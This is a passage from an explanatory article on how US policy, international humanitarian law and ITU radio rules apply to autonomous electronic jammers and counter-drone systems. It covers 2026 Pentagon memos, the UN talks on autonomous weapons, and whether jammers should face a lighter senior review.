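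A jammed drone may hover, return to its starting point, land or fall. The exemption depends on how people intend to use the system, and the intended target is the drone, which is materiel. One unexpected death would not necessarily make the force "lethal", since Directive 3000.03E accepts that non-lethal weapons carry some risk of killing. If people occupied 0.1% of the ground around a remote base and 20% of the ground at a festival (invented figures), a drone falling at random would hit someone in one of every 1,000 falls at the base and one of every five at the festival. Planners who expected to jam drones over the festival would find it hard to argue that the deaths were unforeseen.

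A modified version of a jammer that senior officials have approved needs a new review if features such as its algorithms or targets "substantially differ" from the approved ones and fall outside the approval. A new set of channel values probably wouldn't require a review, but a change that lets the jammer select civilian satellites probably would. An exempt jammer has no senior approval to compare the new version with, so its owners would have to check whether it was still exempt and then retest it as described in the previous section.

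### What changed in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the department to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, a deadline that fell on 3 September, and to review it every year. The memorandum does not mention electronic attack or the exemption for non-lethal force. It provides for a classified annex, so part of the resulting policy may stay secret.

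The memorandum does require military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Monitoring outcomes could be hard for a jammer's operators, who often can't tell whether it has worked or whom else it has affected. The law firm Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) suggested that the update could radically change the US approach to AI-enabled warfare.

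No revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon has meanwhile continued setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for uncrewed systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives October 2027 as the target for the command's initial operations and does not mention a new autonomy policy. Unless the department has replaced the 2023 text without announcing it, the exemption still stands and is still unclear.

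The department had already revised its doctrine on how US forces choose targets in April, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. The doctrine is unclassified but unpublished. It describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates actions, and envisages future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too much on AI and keeps commanders responsible for effects and for compliance with the law of war.

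Asked about the report, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This does not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the disputed passages concern the future. The official did not say whether starting to jam a radar is a "critical operational decision", so it is unclear whether the statement covers jamming. The quoted passages don't mention jamming either, so they are evidence only of the department's general direction.

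The September 2026 counter-drone memo, which limits repeat safety reviews, has more immediate effects. Officials who handle counter-drone requests must treat any delay as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). The memo also calls for a single process to cut the time for software security approvals from months to days or weeks for systems that have passed testing.

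Spectrum approval is harder to speed up, because a jammer at a US base can disturb civilian services that other government agencies oversee, and Defense Secretary Hegseth can't give consent on their behalf. He can speed up his own department's requests, and he gave its chief information officer 30 days to review how its organisations submit them to the interdepartmental authorities and to recommend ways to accelerate approval.

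*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a new version of the guidance, dated 5 November. Officials must now record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. Completed legal reviews go to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The new version also drops a sentence about lawyers helping to coordinate a fielding review, though that may only reflect a change in who does the work.

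The memo keeps the legal reviews but changes the incentives around approvals. An official who refuses a jammer because it might disturb an airport creates a record of the refusal, but the published accounts mention no similar record for an official who approves one too quickly. Senior review would not offset these incentives for many counter-drone jammers at bases, because they would qualify for the exemption for supervised defence.

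### When jamming counts as an attack

US policy can make a jammer easier to approve, but it can't change international law. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Lawyers generally judge whether an act is violent by its expected consequences, so a cyber operation that opens a dam and floods a village is an attack, even though nobody fires a weapon.

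On this approach, blocking a military radar for 20 minutes is usually not an attack, because nothing breaks and the radar recovers when the jamming stops. Jamming becomes an attack if people can reasonably expect it to kill, injure or cause physical damage, for example by making a drone fall on a crowd or an airliner lose its way near mountains. A counter-drone jammer could therefore be exempt from senior review as "non-lethal" under US policy, but using it could still be an "attack" under international law.

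Lawyers disagree about the cases in between, particularly whether an object counts as damaged when it stops working. The ICRC holds that disabling a computer can be an attack even without physical damage, while some governments require physical harm. Ordinary jamming is hard to classify under either view because it leaves the equipment unharmed but useless while the signal lasts.

The classification matters because attacks carry extra duties. Attackers must aim only at military objectives, take feasible precautions, and refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If an autonomous jammer chooses its own targets, the commander has to make that judgement about every target the authorised limits allow. A commander who permits it to jam 40 radio networks, for example, needs some knowledge of who relies on each of them.

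Some rules apply even to jamming that falls short of an attack. Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, and medical services have special protection. The protocol also forbids the misuse of protected signals, such as those that identify medical aircraft. Software that generates deceptive waveforms could imitate such a signal by accident, so its designers need to exclude those signal patterns as well as protected frequencies.

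Article 36 requires states to decide whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. The wording is broad enough to include a jammer even if a state refuses to call it a weapon. States must carry out this review when they study, develop, acquire or adopt the system, all of which happen before it learns anything in the field. If the jammer later learns to disrupt a new kind of target, it should be reviewed again, though a small change in its channel preferences probably would not require this.

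The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts many of its principles as customary law. The 2023 directive requires a legal review before an autonomous weapon system is acquired or modified, whether or not senior officials must approve it. Like Article 36, the directive leaves open whether a change the system makes to itself is a "modification".

### What radio law adds

The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio and telecommunications, binds its member states. Article 45 requires radio stations to avoid harmful interference with other members' authorised services. Harmful interference includes any that endangers radio navigation or another safety service. On its own, Article 45 would rule out most jamming that crosses a border.

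Article 48, however, leaves states their "entire freedom with regard to military radio installations", and requires these installations to observe the rules on distress calls and harmful interference only "so far as possible". This requirement still has some force in peacetime, when a navy testing a jammer could usually choose a time and place that avoid disrupting civilian aircraft, but a government fighting for survival would claim that much less was possible.

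Lawyers also debate how far the ITU rules still apply between countries at war with each other. Neutral countries have stronger grounds to complain about interference. When it disrupted flights to Estonia, for example, the airline and its passengers were not parties to any war.

The ITU cannot punish states that break its rules or force them to comply. In 2024 its Radio Regulations Board considered complaints from several European countries about interference with their satellites, which measurements traced to areas of Russia, including Kaliningrad. The board could only ask Russia to stop any deliberate interference and investigate. The rules are probably more useful to a force that wants to obey them, because they list distress, navigation and safety services that its planners must protect. Engineers can turn that list into limits for a run-time monitor.

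### The UN talks and national policies

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding agreement by 2026. The group of government experts that conducts the talks had a mandate to draft elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding, and to report to a conference of the treaty's members in November 2026. Because the talks require consensus, a single government can block a result.

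No treaty on autonomous weapons was in force at the end of 2026, whatever the conference decided, because a new protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states accept it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that more states and campaign groups are seeking to have these weapons regulated or banned for ethical reasons. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the talks in September 2025.

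The experts' draft text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system roughly as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. States have argued over the word "lethal", partly because a weapon can be unlawful without killing anyone. A jammer that only interrupts signals almost certainly falls outside the description if the word stays. It might fall outside even if the word is removed, because it is unclear from the text whether interrupting a signal makes something a "weapon". A jammer that selects targets for a missile is more likely to be included, as part of the combination.

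National policies use different phrases for human control:

| Government or body | Public position on people's role | What it could mean for a jammer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Covers non-kinetic force, with an unclear exemption from senior review |
| United Kingdom | "Appropriate human oversight" and "context-appropriate human involvement" | Applies to defence AI in general |
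| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Applies to defence AI in general |
| China | Opposes a narrow class of lethal weapons that nobody can stop | Would leave out most jammers |

The British and NATO wording comes from policies on the use of AI, as The Cove reports. These policies can therefore cover a cognitive radio that the US directive leaves out because it is not a weapon. But a jammer that acts alone on simple fixed rules might not count as AI, although it would be autonomous under the US definition. The British and NATO phrases leave most of the detail to whoever decides what is "appropriate". Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it must carry out Article 36 reviews whichever label it uses.

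China's definition, published in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, lists five features: the weapons are lethal, operate without human involvement from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and evolve by learning in ways that exceed human expectations. A jammer that learns might have the last feature, but few jammers would have all five. An army could also build a highly autonomous weapon with an off switch and argue that the definition did not cover it. China, too, is a party to Additional Protocol I, but it has published much less than the United States about how it approves individual weapons, so its diplomatic position is a poor guide to what its forces may field.

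### Whether jammers should have a lighter review

The strongest reason for the US exemption is that most jamming does limited and temporary harm. A radar can recover from 20 minutes of jamming but not from a missile strike. If an autonomous jammer needed senior review and a missile with an operator-selected target did not, a commander might use the missile because it was available sooner, causing more harm than the jammer would have.

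Supporters can add that an aircraft under attack can't wait for approval from Washington, and that an opponent may change its radar's waveform long before two rounds of senior review are complete. Reviewing routine jammers could also leave senior officials less time to review weapons that kill.

Officials review a system and its intended uses rather than each response, which weakens the argument from speed. They could approve a jammer that creates new waveforms within set limits, and would need to review it again only if it went beyond those limits. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, and the exemptions for supervised defence already cover much of the equipment that protects crews.

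One reason for stricter review is that a jammer's harm depends on who relies on the signal. The same transmission might inconvenience a radar crew, leave an ambulance without directions or interfere with hundreds of flights. Classifying the target as materiel or the jammer as "non-lethal" doesn't account for these differences, and the jammer's operators may never learn what harm they caused. Mistakenly jamming a warning system could also alarm a nuclear power. Diplomats and nuclear policy specialists can assess that danger better than the office that buys the jammer.

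Senior officials might not find many problems, however. A briefing to three busy people is unlikely to reveal that a system's reward function ignores interference with other users, while a good test might. The Pentagon doesn't discuss individual reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether any have changed a weapon's design. More time on a test range might prevent more accidents than another senior approval.

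The case for a lighter review is convincing for jammers that defend their own vehicle or attack only emitters that an operator has selected. It is much less convincing for a jammer that searches a wide area for its own targets, can disrupt satellites or navigation that civilians share, passes targets to lethal weapons, or keeps what it has learned from one mission to the next. The Pentagon could write that distinction into the revised directive in a few lines. Whether a jammer is "in accordance with" a policy that excludes jamming would then matter less.
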